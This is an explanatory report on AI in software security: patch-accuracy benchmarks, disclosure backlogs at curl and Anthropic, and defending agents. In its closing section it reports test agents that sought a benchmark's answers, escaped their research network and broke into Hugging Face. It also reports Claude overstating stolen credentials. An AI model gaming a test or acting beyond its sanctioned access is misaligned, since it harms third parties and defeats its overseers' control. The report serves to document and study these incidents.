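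Teams took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch. DARPA also gives an average cost of about $152 per task, but this figure covers more than patches. According to the *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, slides hosted by Trail of Bits, the company that came second, a successful task could be a patch, an input that proved a flaw existed, an assessment of a bug report, or a bundle linking these. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws they patched. That overstates the cost of one patch, because the money also paid for several teams to work on the same flaws and for the search for real flaws, but $152 understates it.

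DARPA credits the teams with finding 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and patching 11. All 11 patches were for Java programs, and the six real flaws in C programs went unpatched. Zhang, Park and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws and 12 patches using the full competition records (*SoK*, 2026).

Many of the planted flaws were fairly easy. Zhang, Park and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer on the same programs under laboratory conditions, and it found 34 of the 63. The finalists found 22 that the fuzzer could not, mostly because language models could interpret the code and produce input in complicated formats. A few flaws were backdoors that the organisers had labelled with the word "flag", and an agent only had to delete them.

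Reliable engineering mattered as much as clever methods. The systems that finished second and third stopped working partway through the competition, while the winner, Atlantis, kept scoring to the end. When removing duplicates, some systems also treated five very similar flaws in one program as a single flaw, although they were on different lines of the same function. Three systems still patched flaws in that function that they had not proved existed, in some cases because they recognised the repeated pattern and fixed every instance.

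### How a patch can pass and still be wrong

The usual way to test a patch is to rerun the original exploit and then the program's own tests. The 2016 patch for plexus-utils stopped the original attack by rejecting any file whose path didn't begin with the destination folder's path. But a neighbouring folder's name can begin with the same characters as the destination folder's name, so an attacker could still write files there. The second patch fixed this by comparing whole folder names.

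*The History Is the Detector* (2026) uses a slightly stricter test. The exploit has to work before the patch, fail after it, and work again once the patch is removed. This shows that the patch, rather than a fault in the test set-up, stopped the exploit. All 23 of the study's AI-written patches passed, though only 11 were for an independent product. But the first plexus-utils patch would have passed too, because the test uses only one exploit.

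An agent can also repair the wrong part of a program. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from mruby, which runs Ruby programs by translating them into simpler instructions and then carrying those out. The mistake was in the translation, but the crash came later. An agent added a check where the crash happened. This stopped that crash, but similar operations could still cause one, and some valid programs would silently give wrong answers.

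*Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) explains why more tests don't fully solve the problem of patches that leave a flaw's cause in place. An exploit, test or fuzzer checks only the routes its input takes through the program, so two patches can pass the same checks even if only one repairs the cause. An expert reviewer can usually tell them apart, but review is slow.

### How often patches are wrong

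Zhang, Park and colleagues asked two simple agents to patch the DARPA flaws and gave them an exploit input for each flaw. Both agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was already old by 2026. Two people reviewed every patch that passed the automatic checks. They rejected 20 of the 53 patches from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and 26 of the 57 from an agent built for security work. Some of the rejected patches hid the crash, some fixed only one route to the flaw, and others changed what the program did or added new bugs.

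The finalists' own patches varied even more in accuracy. Atlantis got 83.8 per cent right and Trail of Bits 79.2 per cent, while two other teams got less than a third right, largely because they submitted many bad patches for one or two programs. The more accurate systems tended to test each patch against several exploits, have a model review it, or run a fuzzer on the patched program.

PatchBench tests newer agents, including OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and an agent that uses Google's Gemini. It contains 213 tasks based on old flaws in C and C++ programs. Shen and colleagues moved each flaw into a newer version of its program and altered the surrounding code, because a quarter of agents' patches on an earlier benchmark closely matched the developers' published fixes. They tested each patch with the original input that caused the crash, related inputs that caused the same crash, and harmless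 inputs that should still give the right output.

| Agent | Stops original crash | Stops related crashes | Preserves normal behaviour | Passes everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis, DARPA's winner | 92.0% | 70.9% | 66.7% | 48.4% |
| OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 64.8% | 44.1% |

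Across all eleven agents, 83.1 per cent of patches stopped the original crash, but only 45.3 per cent passed every test. Raising the budget from $5 to $25 per task improved Codex's result by only about two percentage points. About half of the Codex patches that stopped the original crash but failed a later test added a narrow check near the crash. Human reviewers found that 7.1 per cent of the Codex patches that passed every test still left part of the cause unrepaired.

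Shen and colleagues deliberately chose flaws that developers had fixed somewhere other than where the program crashed, since these are harder to diagnose. Their error rates are therefore not typical of all software. They didn't test GPT-6 Astra, which may do better.

Still, wrong patches limit how much defenders gain from better search. In the earlier illustration, *p* was the chance that defenders close a flaw in time once they have found it. A patch doesn't count if it leaves the flaw open, or if developers have to withdraw it because it breaks something. If defenders used Codex's patches without review, and every flaw were as hard as those in PatchBench, *p* could be at most about 0.59, even if everyone installed patches instantly. When each side starts by finding 20 per cent of the flaws, defenders need a *p* of 0.83 for perfect search to help them.

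Other studies differ on what goes wrong most often. *Why LLMs Fail* (2026) examined 319 AI-written patches for 64 Java flaws. Most largely preserved the program's behaviour but did little for its security, and 51.4 per cent took a fundamentally wrong approach. None of the patches for input-checking flaws worked, compared with 45 per cent of those for infinite loops. A correct diagnosis seems to help a great deal. TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short* describes research in which agents succeeded 65 per cent of the time with good guidance and 15.2 per cent with wrong guidance. The researchers concluded that unreviewed patches do more harm than good on average.

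People also make mistakes. In a small pilot for *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), people working without AI produced effective patches in 7 of 16 attempts. Two more attempts produced "fake fixes", and in five the person ran out of time. Agents should therefore be compared with ordinary developers, whose fixes are sometimes incomplete, as the first plexus-utils patch was.

### Attacking the patch

One way to improve a patch is to have another agent try to break it. In P2Patch, the system that Iranmanesh and colleagues built, one agent writes an exploit for a known flaw and a second agent writes a patch that blocks it. The first agent then looks for a different exploit that still works on the patched program. If it finds one, the system adds it to the list of exploits that the final patch has to block:

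new list = old list + new working exploit

The cycle repeats until the attacking agent fails or reaches a limit. The system runs every exploit itself rather than relying on either agent's claim of success. It also checks that the patch hasn't broken anything that used to work. For plexus-utils, the second round might have produced an archive that wrote to the neighbouring folder, which would have exposed the mistake in the first patch before anyone installed it.

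Iranmanesh and colleagues tested P2Patch on 101 known flaws in C, C++ and Java programs. In 41 per cent of runs, the attacking agent found a different working exploit after the patch had blocked the first one. The researchers scored the final patches against exploits that the agents had never seen. P2Patch blocked 84.7 per cent of the exploits that the developers' official fix blocked, compared with 78.1 per cent for Claude Code working in a single pass. Of the exploits that still worked after the official fix, P2Patch blocked 62.5 per cent and Claude Code blocked 42.1 per cent.

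The improvement is useful but leaves many exploits working, and a failed search for new ones doesn't prove that none exist. The method also depends on an agent that can and will write exploits, so safeguards that stop agents from writing them could make defenders' patches worse. Attackers can use the same technique on a patch once it is public.

Defenders can also use better tests. Yu, Shi and colleagues (2026) note that when human developers fix a flaw, they often add tests that show where the cause lies and how the program should behave afterwards. Researchers can run these tests on an agent's patch for an old flaw. A new flaw has no such tests yet and no correct patch to compare with, so someone has to decide what the program should do.

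That decision takes more work than writing the patch. Running the two simple agents that Zhang, Park and colleagues tested on the DARPA flaws cost about $341 in AI model usage, and reviewing their patches by hand took two person-weeks.

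## How a repair reaches the machines in use

After a reviewer approves a patch, it still has to reach every machine that runs the software. Several groups of people handle it on the way, and each can add days or months to the exposure window.

### From report to installation

Daniel Stenberg has worked for almost thirty years on curl, a free data-transfer program and library that thousands of other products use. His *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026) and later posts describe how the project handled a serious flaw in autumn 2026.

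A researcher at Anthropic found the flaw with an AI scanning tool and reported it privately on 15 September, with everything the maintainers needed to reproduce it. The maintainers then triaged the report, which means deciding whether it describes a real flaw and how serious that flaw is. They confirmed the flaw within hours and rated it "high", a rating they had given only twice since 2021.

The maintainers then had to repair the flaw and decide when to release the repair. They moved the next release of curl two weeks earlier, but no further, because they were wary that rushing would introduce new mistakes. The new version came out on 14 October, 29 days after the report, and the project published the details of the flaw the same day. People in security usually call this publication "disclosure", although some also use the word for the private report.

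The last step is installation. Many users get curl as part of an operating system or another product, so they have to wait for its supplier to include the new version. The curl project gives Linux distributors and paying customers advance notice of serious flaws, which should shorten the wait.

How much of this delay counts as exposure depends on when attackers learn of the flaw. Suppose a company installed the new curl on 28 October. If an attacker had found the flaw on 25 September and could use it at once, the company was exposed for 33 days. If attackers learned of it only from the release and needed two days to write an exploit, the company was exposed for 12 days. Slow triage and repair do harm when somebody else finds the flaw or the details leak, and slow installation also does harm whenever attackers study the patch.

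### What a patch gives away

In mid-October, the Linux kernel's developers repaired a flaw that could let an attacker take over some servers without logging in. The four-line repair makes the kernel wait until nothing is reading a piece of memory before releasing it. Anyone who compared the old and new code could see where the kernel had been releasing memory too early.

Many servers run a Linux kernel packaged by a distributor. On 31 October, two large distributors, Ubuntu and Red Hat, still listed their kernels as vulnerable, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). The security researcher Marcus Hutchins counted about 2.1 million servers offering the network feature an attacker would need, and saw scans that looked like a search for this flaw. Hackaday had seen no mass exploitation by early November.

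AI makes it easier to learn from a patch. Stenberg says that as soon as the curl project announces a set of fixes, many researchers run them through AI models to look for similar mistakes nearby or gaps in the repairs. These researchers report what they find, but attackers can use the same method.

Researchers and vendors try to limit the danger by agreeing when to publish details of a vulnerability. Anthropic describes the convention as publishing 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner, so that users have time to update. The delay protects users of open-source software less, because anyone can read the repaired code as soon as it appears.

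Secrecy also works only while nobody else has the information. The developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to servers remotely, say they have several times seen AI tools find a security bug and a different researcher then find it independently. They now plan to release fixes more often instead of saving them up, Hackaday reports. In November the research firm Calif published a flaw in Java early because the details had leaked, and Java's developers issued fixes the same afternoon, Hackaday says. A leak had also led Calif to publish a PHP flaw early the month before.

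### How quickly attackers and users react

The Zero Day Clock's average time from disclosure to exploitation is less than a day. Some dated cases from autumn 2026 show how much the speed of each step can vary.

| Case | Interval | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe website certificates | From the report to Chrome blocking them | Within two hours |
| OpenSSH flaw | From Hackaday's first coverage to a US government listing as exploited | Three days |
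| Serious curl flaw | From the report to a release that fixed it | 29 days |
| Linux kernel flaw | From the original repair to fixed versions from Ubuntu and Red Hat | More than two weeks |

These cases made the news, so they aren't typical, and none shows when ordinary organisations installed a fix. Only records from the machines themselves would show that, not a vendor's release date or the date an organisation says it will update.

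Lists of exploited flaws give a better idea of how many patches are urgent. From January to mid-November 2026, about 95,000 flaws received a CVE number, the standard public identifier for a vulnerability. Only about 200 of them (0.2 per cent) were on CISA's list of flaws known to be exploited. Microsoft fixed nearly 1,100 flaws in November, and Hackaday reports that attackers were known to be using one of them.

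Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, told the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that the company had also found no year-on-year growth in the number of exploited flaws in the first half of 2026. VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but its finding is consistent with CISA's list. Administrators who can't install every update can therefore start by fixing the listed flaws, although a flaw is listed only after someone has used it in an attack.

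The numbers could change if exploits become cheap. In October, OpenAI ran an automated search of the Linux kernel with an unreleased model. According to Hackaday, it found 2,300 candidate bugs and produced 948 working exploits that let an ordinary user take full control of a desktop machine, at about $1,280 each. An attacker would first need a way onto the machine. OpenAI says it is reporting the bugs and submitting patches, starting with the most serious.

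### The backlog on 2 November 2026

Anthropic (2026) maintains a dashboard of flaws its models have found in open-source software. It is the best public record of how repairs lag behind AI discovery of flaws. A flaw is "disclosed" when Anthropic has told the maintainers, usually in private, and "patched upstream" when the original project has released a fix.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidate findings | 37,966 |
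| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms as real | 6,009 |
| Disclosed to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Disclosed directly, without that review | 3,225 |
| Total disclosed | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched upstream | 629 |

Most candidates are stuck before they reach a maintainer. Six outside firms reproduce the findings, rate them and write the reports, and Anthropic says this human work limits the pace. Roughly 28,000 candidates had neither gone through that review nor reached a maintainer directly. Some are probably duplicates or mistakes.

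Maintainers have patched about 12 per cent of the flaws disclosed to them, up from 6 per cent on 22 May. On that date, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, as quoted by Coopersmith (2026), listed 97 patches for 1,596 disclosed flaws. But the number of disclosed flaws without a patch has roughly tripled since then, from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* reports that a serious bug takes about two weeks to fix on average. That average presumably leaves out the bugs still waiting for a fix. Some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down.

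### Why one count is 629 and another is 217

Garrity counted only 217 fixed vulnerabilities for the same date, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). He used Anthropic's public ledger of findings it has reported or plans to report. The ledger's 7,349 entries were 217 fixed flaws, 4,866 that maintainers knew about, 193 Anthropic had not yet reported, 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings.

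The ledger and the dashboard show nearly the same number of flaws reported to maintainers. The ledger's 217 patched flaws and the 4,866 it lists only as disclosed add up to 5,083, four fewer than the dashboard's total. The other 412 patched flaws are therefore probably among those 4,866.

Anthropic does not explain the difference, but its *About this dashboard* (2026) says the ledger names the project affected by a finding only when the finding's disclosure window closes. Until then, an entry may list a patched flaw only as disclosed. This delay gives users time to install the patch before attackers learn where to look.

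The usual 45-day wait probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the dashboard and the ledger. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found 421 patches on the dashboard and 202 in the ledger in September. By November, the 45 days had passed for all 421, but the ledger listed only 15 more fixed flaws. Anthropic may keep some details private for longer, may have removed some findings as duplicates, or may be slow to update the ledger.

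The 629 figure is the better estimate of how many flaws maintainers have repaired, but outsiders can check only the 217. Comparing either number with all 37,966 candidates is a poor way to judge how quickly maintainers work, because maintainers have never seen most of those candidates. Neither number measures how many users are safer, since, as Anthropic notes, an upstream patch may not be widely installed.

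Anthropic also reports that 94.2 per cent of reviewed findings were real. This rate excludes findings that Anthropic sent directly to maintainers, and it includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers may decide not to fix. It is a fair measure of whether the models describe real bugs, but a poor one of how many serious, previously unknown flaws they find. In September Garrity compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way. He also found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

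### What curl's maintainers received

During 2025 and early 2026, curl received so many worthless AI-written reports that it closed its reward programme on 1 February. When the project returned to the reporting platform HackerOne in March, the worthless reports had stopped. Reports were now accurate and arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, which was itself more than double the earlier rate (Stenberg, 2026, *High-Quality Chaos*).

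Better reports took more work because the maintainers could no longer dismiss them quickly. That spring the project had a record twelve confirmed flaws waiting for a single release, and Stenberg thought he might have to cut his hours. The maintainers refused all vulnerability reports in July so that they could rest. Stenberg writes that by November they had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year.

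The finds vary greatly in value. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes an AI scan of 178,000 lines of curl's code in May that led to one confirmed vulnerability. The flaw from September was one of the worst in curl for a long time. It could in principle have let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine, though Stenberg thinks a crash was much more likely.

In early November, after curl joined Anthropic's scanning service, curl's maintainers received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. They judged five to be real vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs and three weren't bugs. The remaining report was completely wrong, and its proposed repair would have introduced the flaw it described.

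In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg says the reports were of high quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities. About 80 per cent of them described ordinary bugs, compared with an average of 43 per cent for reports earlier in the year. Part of the increase may be because curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability. He also says AI models tend to find odd combinations of options that no real application would use. The maintainers still want to fix bugs, and eleven of those in the email were outstanding when he wrote.

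Since 26 October, curl has required researchers to report flaws of low or medium severity publicly. More than 90 per cent of earlier reports were rated below high severity, so most reports should now be public. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly more time to use a flaw before a release fixes it. He hopes that outsiders will help to check the reports and spot faults in the repairs.

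### Organisations that patch late

Murphy and Stone expect cheap AI labour to bring more attacks on trailing-edge organisations, and a flood of patches can make the position of these organisations worse. Geer's formula for the number of flaws in a program also works for patches that an organisation has not installed:

published flaws still open = new patches per month × average months before installation

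Microsoft fixed about 100 flaws a month in 2025. An organisation that ran all the affected products and took two months to install each fix would have had about 200 published flaws open at any time. At the November 2026 rate, the same delay would leave about 2,200 open. To get back to 200, the organisation would have to install each fix within about five and a half days. No organisation runs everything Microsoft makes, but if the increase is spread evenly across products, one that runs only some of them would see its open flaws grow by the same factor.

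There is little sign so far that attackers are using many more of these published flaws, since the number exploited has stayed roughly level. But this is weak evidence against Murphy and Stone. An attacker can break into thousands of late patchers through one old flaw, so attacks on them could rise sharply without lengthening CISA's list.

Faster repair also shortens the wait by the smallest proportion for those who install fixes last. Suppose curl had released its October fix one day after the report instead of 29. A hospital with the average delay of 471 days that Guo, Potter and colleagues reported would have had the fix after 472 days instead of 500, about 6 per cent sooner. A user whose software updates itself the next day would have had it after two days instead of 30.

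A hospital needs to test whether an update will interrupt treatment. A utility may not know whose update it needs. In another post, Stenberg describes a meeting with a large American power company that had found an outdated copy of curl's library in a Windows system folder. The company asked him to update it, but he couldn't, because thousands of Windows applications use the library, many install their own copy, and replacing a copy with the wrong version could crash the application. The company had to work out which application used the file, then get a new version from that application's maker.

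The Java flaw in November posed a similar problem. It was in the runtime, the software that runs Java programs, so tools that check a program's libraries couldn't find it. Administrators had to replace every copy of the runtime, including those inside containers, which bundle a program with the software it needs. They could switch off the vulnerable feature in the meantime, but only where they knew Java was running.

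Small firms often have nobody to do this sort of search. CSET analyst Jessica Ji told IT Brew that infrastructure providers find patching very difficult, and that it is unclear how much organisations with few resources will benefit from AI search (*Anthropic's Glasswing spreads its wings*). Small firms may benefit most from repairs that they don't have to install themselves.

### Helping maintainers

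Sending a patch with the report can shorten the wait for a fix. In *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic promises a candidate patch where its tools can produce one, and help turning it into a finished repair. Stenberg says that some of the patches proposed for the 45 reports to curl were almost exactly right, but more often people had to analyse the report and write the fix. He still recommends sending patches, because a mostly correct one can save work.

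A tested patch would help more than an untested one, but the mistakes in plexus-utils and PatchBench showed that the test has to cover more than the original exploit. Reports to curl now usually include a good reproducer, a small program that triggers the bug, and maintainers can turn this program into a permanent test. This is evidence that AI can take over part of the work, though it doesn't measure how many days a patch saves.

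In October, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a service that scans code at the maintainers' request. Maintainers assess the results themselves, so findings don't have to wait for Anthropic's outside reviewers. The serious curl flaw is good evidence that such scans can be valuable, but the 45 later reports are evidence that they can also shift triage to people with less time for it. Stenberg says curl may reconsider taking part if the findings remain so trivial.

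Duplicates add to that work. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic said in October that it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports directly to maintainers who had asked for everything. The dashboard's figure fell to 3,225 in November, mainly because Anthropic found that many of its reports duplicated each other and stopped counting the duplicates. Maintainers would have less to read if duplicates were removed before the reports were sent, and they could also limit how many arrive each week.

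Paying for maintenance deals with the shortage of time more directly. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic has set up a $35 million Defender Advantage Fund for organisations that help open-source maintainers, but the money comes as credits for using Claude. Credits can pay for searching for flaws and drafting patches, but curl mainly lacks people to make decisions.

Companies that depend on curl could pay for those people, but few seem worried enough to do so. During the pause in July, paying customers kept their support while everyone else could not report flaws. Stenberg had thought this might persuade some companies to buy a support contract, but none did. One month is a small test, but it suggests that companies won't voluntarily buy more contracts just because maintainers are overloaded.

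### Getting patches installed

Automatic updates have the clearest evidence, at least for speed. In October a researcher showed that anyone could work out the secret keys behind eight certificates from eMudhra, an Indian company that vouches for the identity of websites. According to Hackaday, Chrome blocked the certificates within two hours of the report and Mozilla did so in under three. Hackaday expects other software to lag far behind browsers. Blocking a certificate is also simpler than repairing a program, so most patches would take longer.

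Organisations also need protection from bad updates. A vendor can send an update to a few machines first and roll it back (restore the previous version) if something breaks. If a vendor with 100,000 customer machines starts with 1 per cent and waits six hours, a faulty update would break 1,000 machines instead of all of them, but the other 99,000 would stay exposed for six more hours. CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024 shows why this matters, though a machine that can't start may not be able to roll back.

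Old systems can update automatically only if someone still writes patches for them. Microsoft has extended free updates for Windows 10 to October 2027, so people who haven't replaced it can keep patching it until then. After that, they will again be without free updates.

With a hosted service, the provider runs the software and can install a patch once for all its customers. A small clinic that rents its patient records system this way no longer has to patch that system, though it still has to look after its own computers. The case for hosting rests mostly on this reasoning, but a flaw at the provider can also expose many customers at once. In November, attackers used a flaw at Optimizely, a company that tests different versions of web pages, to add malicious code to files that its customers' websites load. This affected 178 organisations, including the BBC and HSBC, according to Hackaday.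 Optimizely has since fixed the flaw, but before then its customers had no patch they could install themselves.

Governments can also make some of these steps compulsory. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of products that contain software, has required vulnerability reporting since 11 September 2026, according to TNW (2026). Less than three months later, it is too early to know whether this has made anyone safer. Reporting could give authorities and users earlier warning, but hospitals and other users would still need to install the patches.

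The United States sets deadlines for installation too, but only for federal agencies. CISA gave them three days to patch the OpenSSH flaw. A private clinic has no such deadline, and one would help only if the clinic had a patch for its equipment and someone able to install it.

Duties are harder to place on volunteers. Before curl's pause in July, the organisation behind CVE numbers told the maintainers they had to respond to some critical flaws within 72 hours. Stenberg replied that they could ignore such reports for a month, and went ahead with the pause. No emergency arose during the pause, so the requirement was not tested.

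## Defending a running network with agents

A hospital that takes a year to install a patch has to keep its network running without it in the meantime. Even a fully patched network is open to someone who logs in with a stolen password. In both cases, the damage depends on how soon somebody notices the intruder and shuts them out. Agents can do much of this work, but their builders rarely let them do it unsupervised.

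### From log to repair

Suppose that at three in the morning a receptionist's account logs in to the server that holds a clinic's backups. A defending agent that collects logs from the clinic's laptops, servers and firewalls flags the login as an anomaly. It checks whether the receptionist is on duty, where the connection came from and what else the account has done. If the answers suggest an intruder, it blocks the address, cancels the password or disconnects the machine. It then restores whatever the intruder changed and puts the machine back into service.

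Fixed rules can do the first check for suspicious activity using little computation. In *ZERO-APT* (2026), which sets an attacking agent against a defending one, a few rules raise alarms and a language model uses the context to dismiss the false ones. As in a real intrusion, the defender has access only to system logs, not to the attacker's plans.

Defensive software that doesn't use a language model follows a script or learns by trial and error in a simulated network. *COHORT* (2026) notes that software trained by trial and error is hard to interpret and to move to a different network. A language model starts with general knowledge of computers and can explain a decision to the person who has to approve it.

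Knowing the network helps most during the investigation. The clinic's agent can look up who owns each account and what each server normally does. An intruder has to work this out by scanning machines and trying passwords, which leaves traces in the logs.

Mistakes cost most when the agent acts, because the clinic may have to turn patients away if it disconnects the wrong server.

### One intrusion in 100,000 events

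False alarms are common because real intrusions are so rare. Suppose a network records 100,000 events, one of which belongs to an intruder, and a detector wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless events:

false alarms = 99,999 × 0.001 ≈ 100

Even if the detector never misses an intruder, only about one alert in 101 is real. An agent that disconnected a machine after every alert would cut off about 100 healthy machines for each infected one. For there to be only one false alarm per real intrusion, the detector's false alarm rate would have to fall to a hundredth of its current level.

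An agent can help by investigating each alert before anyone acts. If it dismisses 95 per cent of false alarms, about five remain for each intrusion, few enough for a small team to check. But if it also dismisses 5 per cent of real alerts, it misses one intrusion in twenty.

The agent can also wait until two detectors flag the same event. If each wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless events, and their errors are independent, both will flag only one harmless event in a million. But an intruder who evades either detector escapes, so if each catches 90 per cent of intruders, the two together catch only 81 per cent. In practice, detectors are seldom independent, because a routine software update can set off several at once.

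Agents still struggle when they have no alert to start from. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) cites a benchmark in which agents must find malicious events in raw Windows logs without hints. Leading models did very badly on it.

### Why defenders get less autonomy

Shahriar and colleagues also compared how much autonomy researchers give attacking and defending systems. They counted a system as fully autonomous if it plans and carries out a whole task with little or no human approval. Of the 47 attacking systems, 39 (83 per cent) met this standard, but only 5 of the 35 defending systems (14 per cent) did. Of the other defending systems, 15 assisted a human operator, 10 needed approval for important decisions, and 5 only gave advice.

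The main reason for the difference is that a defending system's mistakes can do more harm. Researchers often run attacking systems in sandboxes, where the aim is to complete the whole attack and a failed attack harms nobody. A defending system may disconnect machines that people are using, and someone has to answer for that. Shahriar and colleagues therefore see the difference largely as a deliberate choice by developers. They found 27 papers on detecting attacks, but only six on responding to them.

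These figures come from published research systems, so they don't show how much autonomy criminals or security companies give their agents. They do point to a disadvantage for defenders, whose agents may spot an intruder in seconds and then wait for a person to approve a response. How much this delay matters depends on how long it lasts compared with the attack.

### Defending agents against attacking agents

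Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at Alias Robotics, report in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* that defending agents cut attackers' success to between 0 and 55 per cent. They ran an attacking agent on simulated networks, first without a defender and then against a defending agent, using the same harness as in the contest on Hack The Box. The attacker started with little more than an address, while the defender had a map of the network and administrators' passwords.

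The first experiments lasted an hour each, and the measure was how many flags, or hidden strings of text, the attacker collected. Claude Opus 4.6 played both sides in the runs shown here.

| Defence | Flags taken on a network of 6 machines | Flags taken on a network of 30 machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One agent protecting one machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| A separate agent on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
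| One agent controlling every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

Protecting one machine did little, because the attacker went through another machine with the same flaw. A single agent controlling the whole network stopped the attack completely and cost $1.31 on the larger network. Thirty separate agents worked equally well but cost $63.

However, on the larger network these defenders won by blocking connections so thoroughly that nobody could reach the servers. This scores as a perfect defence if only flags are counted, but a company that did this would cut customers off from its website, which is one of the harms a defence should prevent. In another run, the agent blocked all connections to its machine before adding exceptions, and locked itself out.

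The other experiments used more realistic networks from CYBER RANGES, a company that runs exercises for governments and armed forces. The defender had a 30-minute head start in these experiments. On a simulated company network with no defender, the attacker took control of 11 machines in about four hours. Against a defender using Opus 4.6, it took control of six in about twelve hours. Six is 55 per cent of 11, which appears to be the source of the upper end of the headline range.

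The attacker still won, because it gained control of the system that manages the company's accounts. The defender had changed the passwords of those accounts but left the default passwords on the monitoring system. The attacker logged in there and found a record of the defender's commands, which included one of the new passwords.

Even the reduction from eleven machines to six is uncertain. The attacker took eleven in one of the two runs without a defender, but only six in the other because some workstations crashed.

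On a second network, which represented a healthcare provider and a government agency, the defender noticed the attack after 32 minutes and contained it 16 minutes later. The attacker took no machines in almost seven hours. Without a defender, it had taken three machines in a first session of just over four hours, and 16 in total after about 48 hours over several sessions. The defended run was too short to show that the defender could have held out for two days.

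Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also tested alias2-mini, a smaller defending model that an organisation can run on its own hardware. It matched Opus 4.6 in the one-hour experiments and on the second CYBER RANGES network. But on that network it put firewall rules on its own machine instead of on the firewalls that mattered, and the attacker failed mainly because the network already had strong passwords and limits on login attempts. On the company network, alias2-mini detected the attacker in about 20 minutes, compared with two hours for Opus 4.6. It then changed no account passwords and later locked itself out, and the attacker took 11 machines, as many as with no defender.

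The headline range of 0 to 55 per cent leaves out that run and those in which an agent protected only one machine. Each contest on the two CYBER RANGES networks was run only once. The experiments are good evidence that an agent with control of a whole network can harden it within minutes, but much weaker evidence that it can keep services running while doing so, or remove an intruder who is already inside.

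Alias Robotics has also tested a product that protects robots. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) reports that the product cut an attacking agent's success from 79 to 14 per cent on a humanoid robot and from 75 to 8 per cent on a robotic lawn mower. The product combines a defending agent with conventional protections such as a firewall, so these figures don't show how much the agent contributed. The company has a commercial interest in the result.

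### The campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic announced that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about thirty organisations. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people made a handful of important decisions. A few of the attacks succeeded. At its busiest, the campaign sent several requests a second, far faster than a human team could work. Claude also reported finding passwords that turned out not to work, which slowed the attackers down.

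Anthropic noticed the campaign in September from activity on its own service, then closed the accounts and warned affected organisations. A company that hosts a model can see an attacker's requests against many victims, while each victim sees only the attack on its own systems. Nobody has that wider view if the attacker runs an open-weight model, so organisations can't rely on a model's developer to warn them. Anthropic is the only source for this description of the campaign, which makes the share of work done by AI hard to check.

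### The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face is much better documented, because both OpenAI and Hugging Face published reports on it. OpenAI was testing an unreleased model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, which measures how well agents exploit flaws. The agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers and went looking for them. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report.

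| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool warns OpenAI that agents are scanning its research network; staff let the test continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over a server that supplies software packages, and takes it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 8–9 July | Agents reach the internet by exploiting another flaw in the package software |
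| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI notices suspicious activity, connects it to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |

The agents got in by uploading datasets that Hugging Face's servers processed automatically. One dataset made a server reveal its passwords and other secrets, and another let the agents run commands. They gained administrator-level access to a group of servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reprints Hugging Face's finding that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected to the test.

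Hugging Face noticed the intrusion with the help of AI. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that a language model separates real signals from everyday noise in the company's security alerts. The combination of several signals revealed the break-in, much as in the example of two detectors.

The dates suggest that detection took longer than Maschmeyer implied by calling it almost immediate. The agents broke in on a Saturday and moved between internal systems over the weekend. Hugging Face wrote on the following Thursday that it had detected them earlier that week, and the last action in its records was on Monday afternoon. The company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week.

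Those hours mattered because the attack moved quickly. Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026), a company blog post based on the published timeline, puts the time from the first foothold to full control of a server at 4 hours and 53 minutes. A person could still have interrupted the attack if they took half an hour to approve a response, but not if they first saw the alert on Monday.

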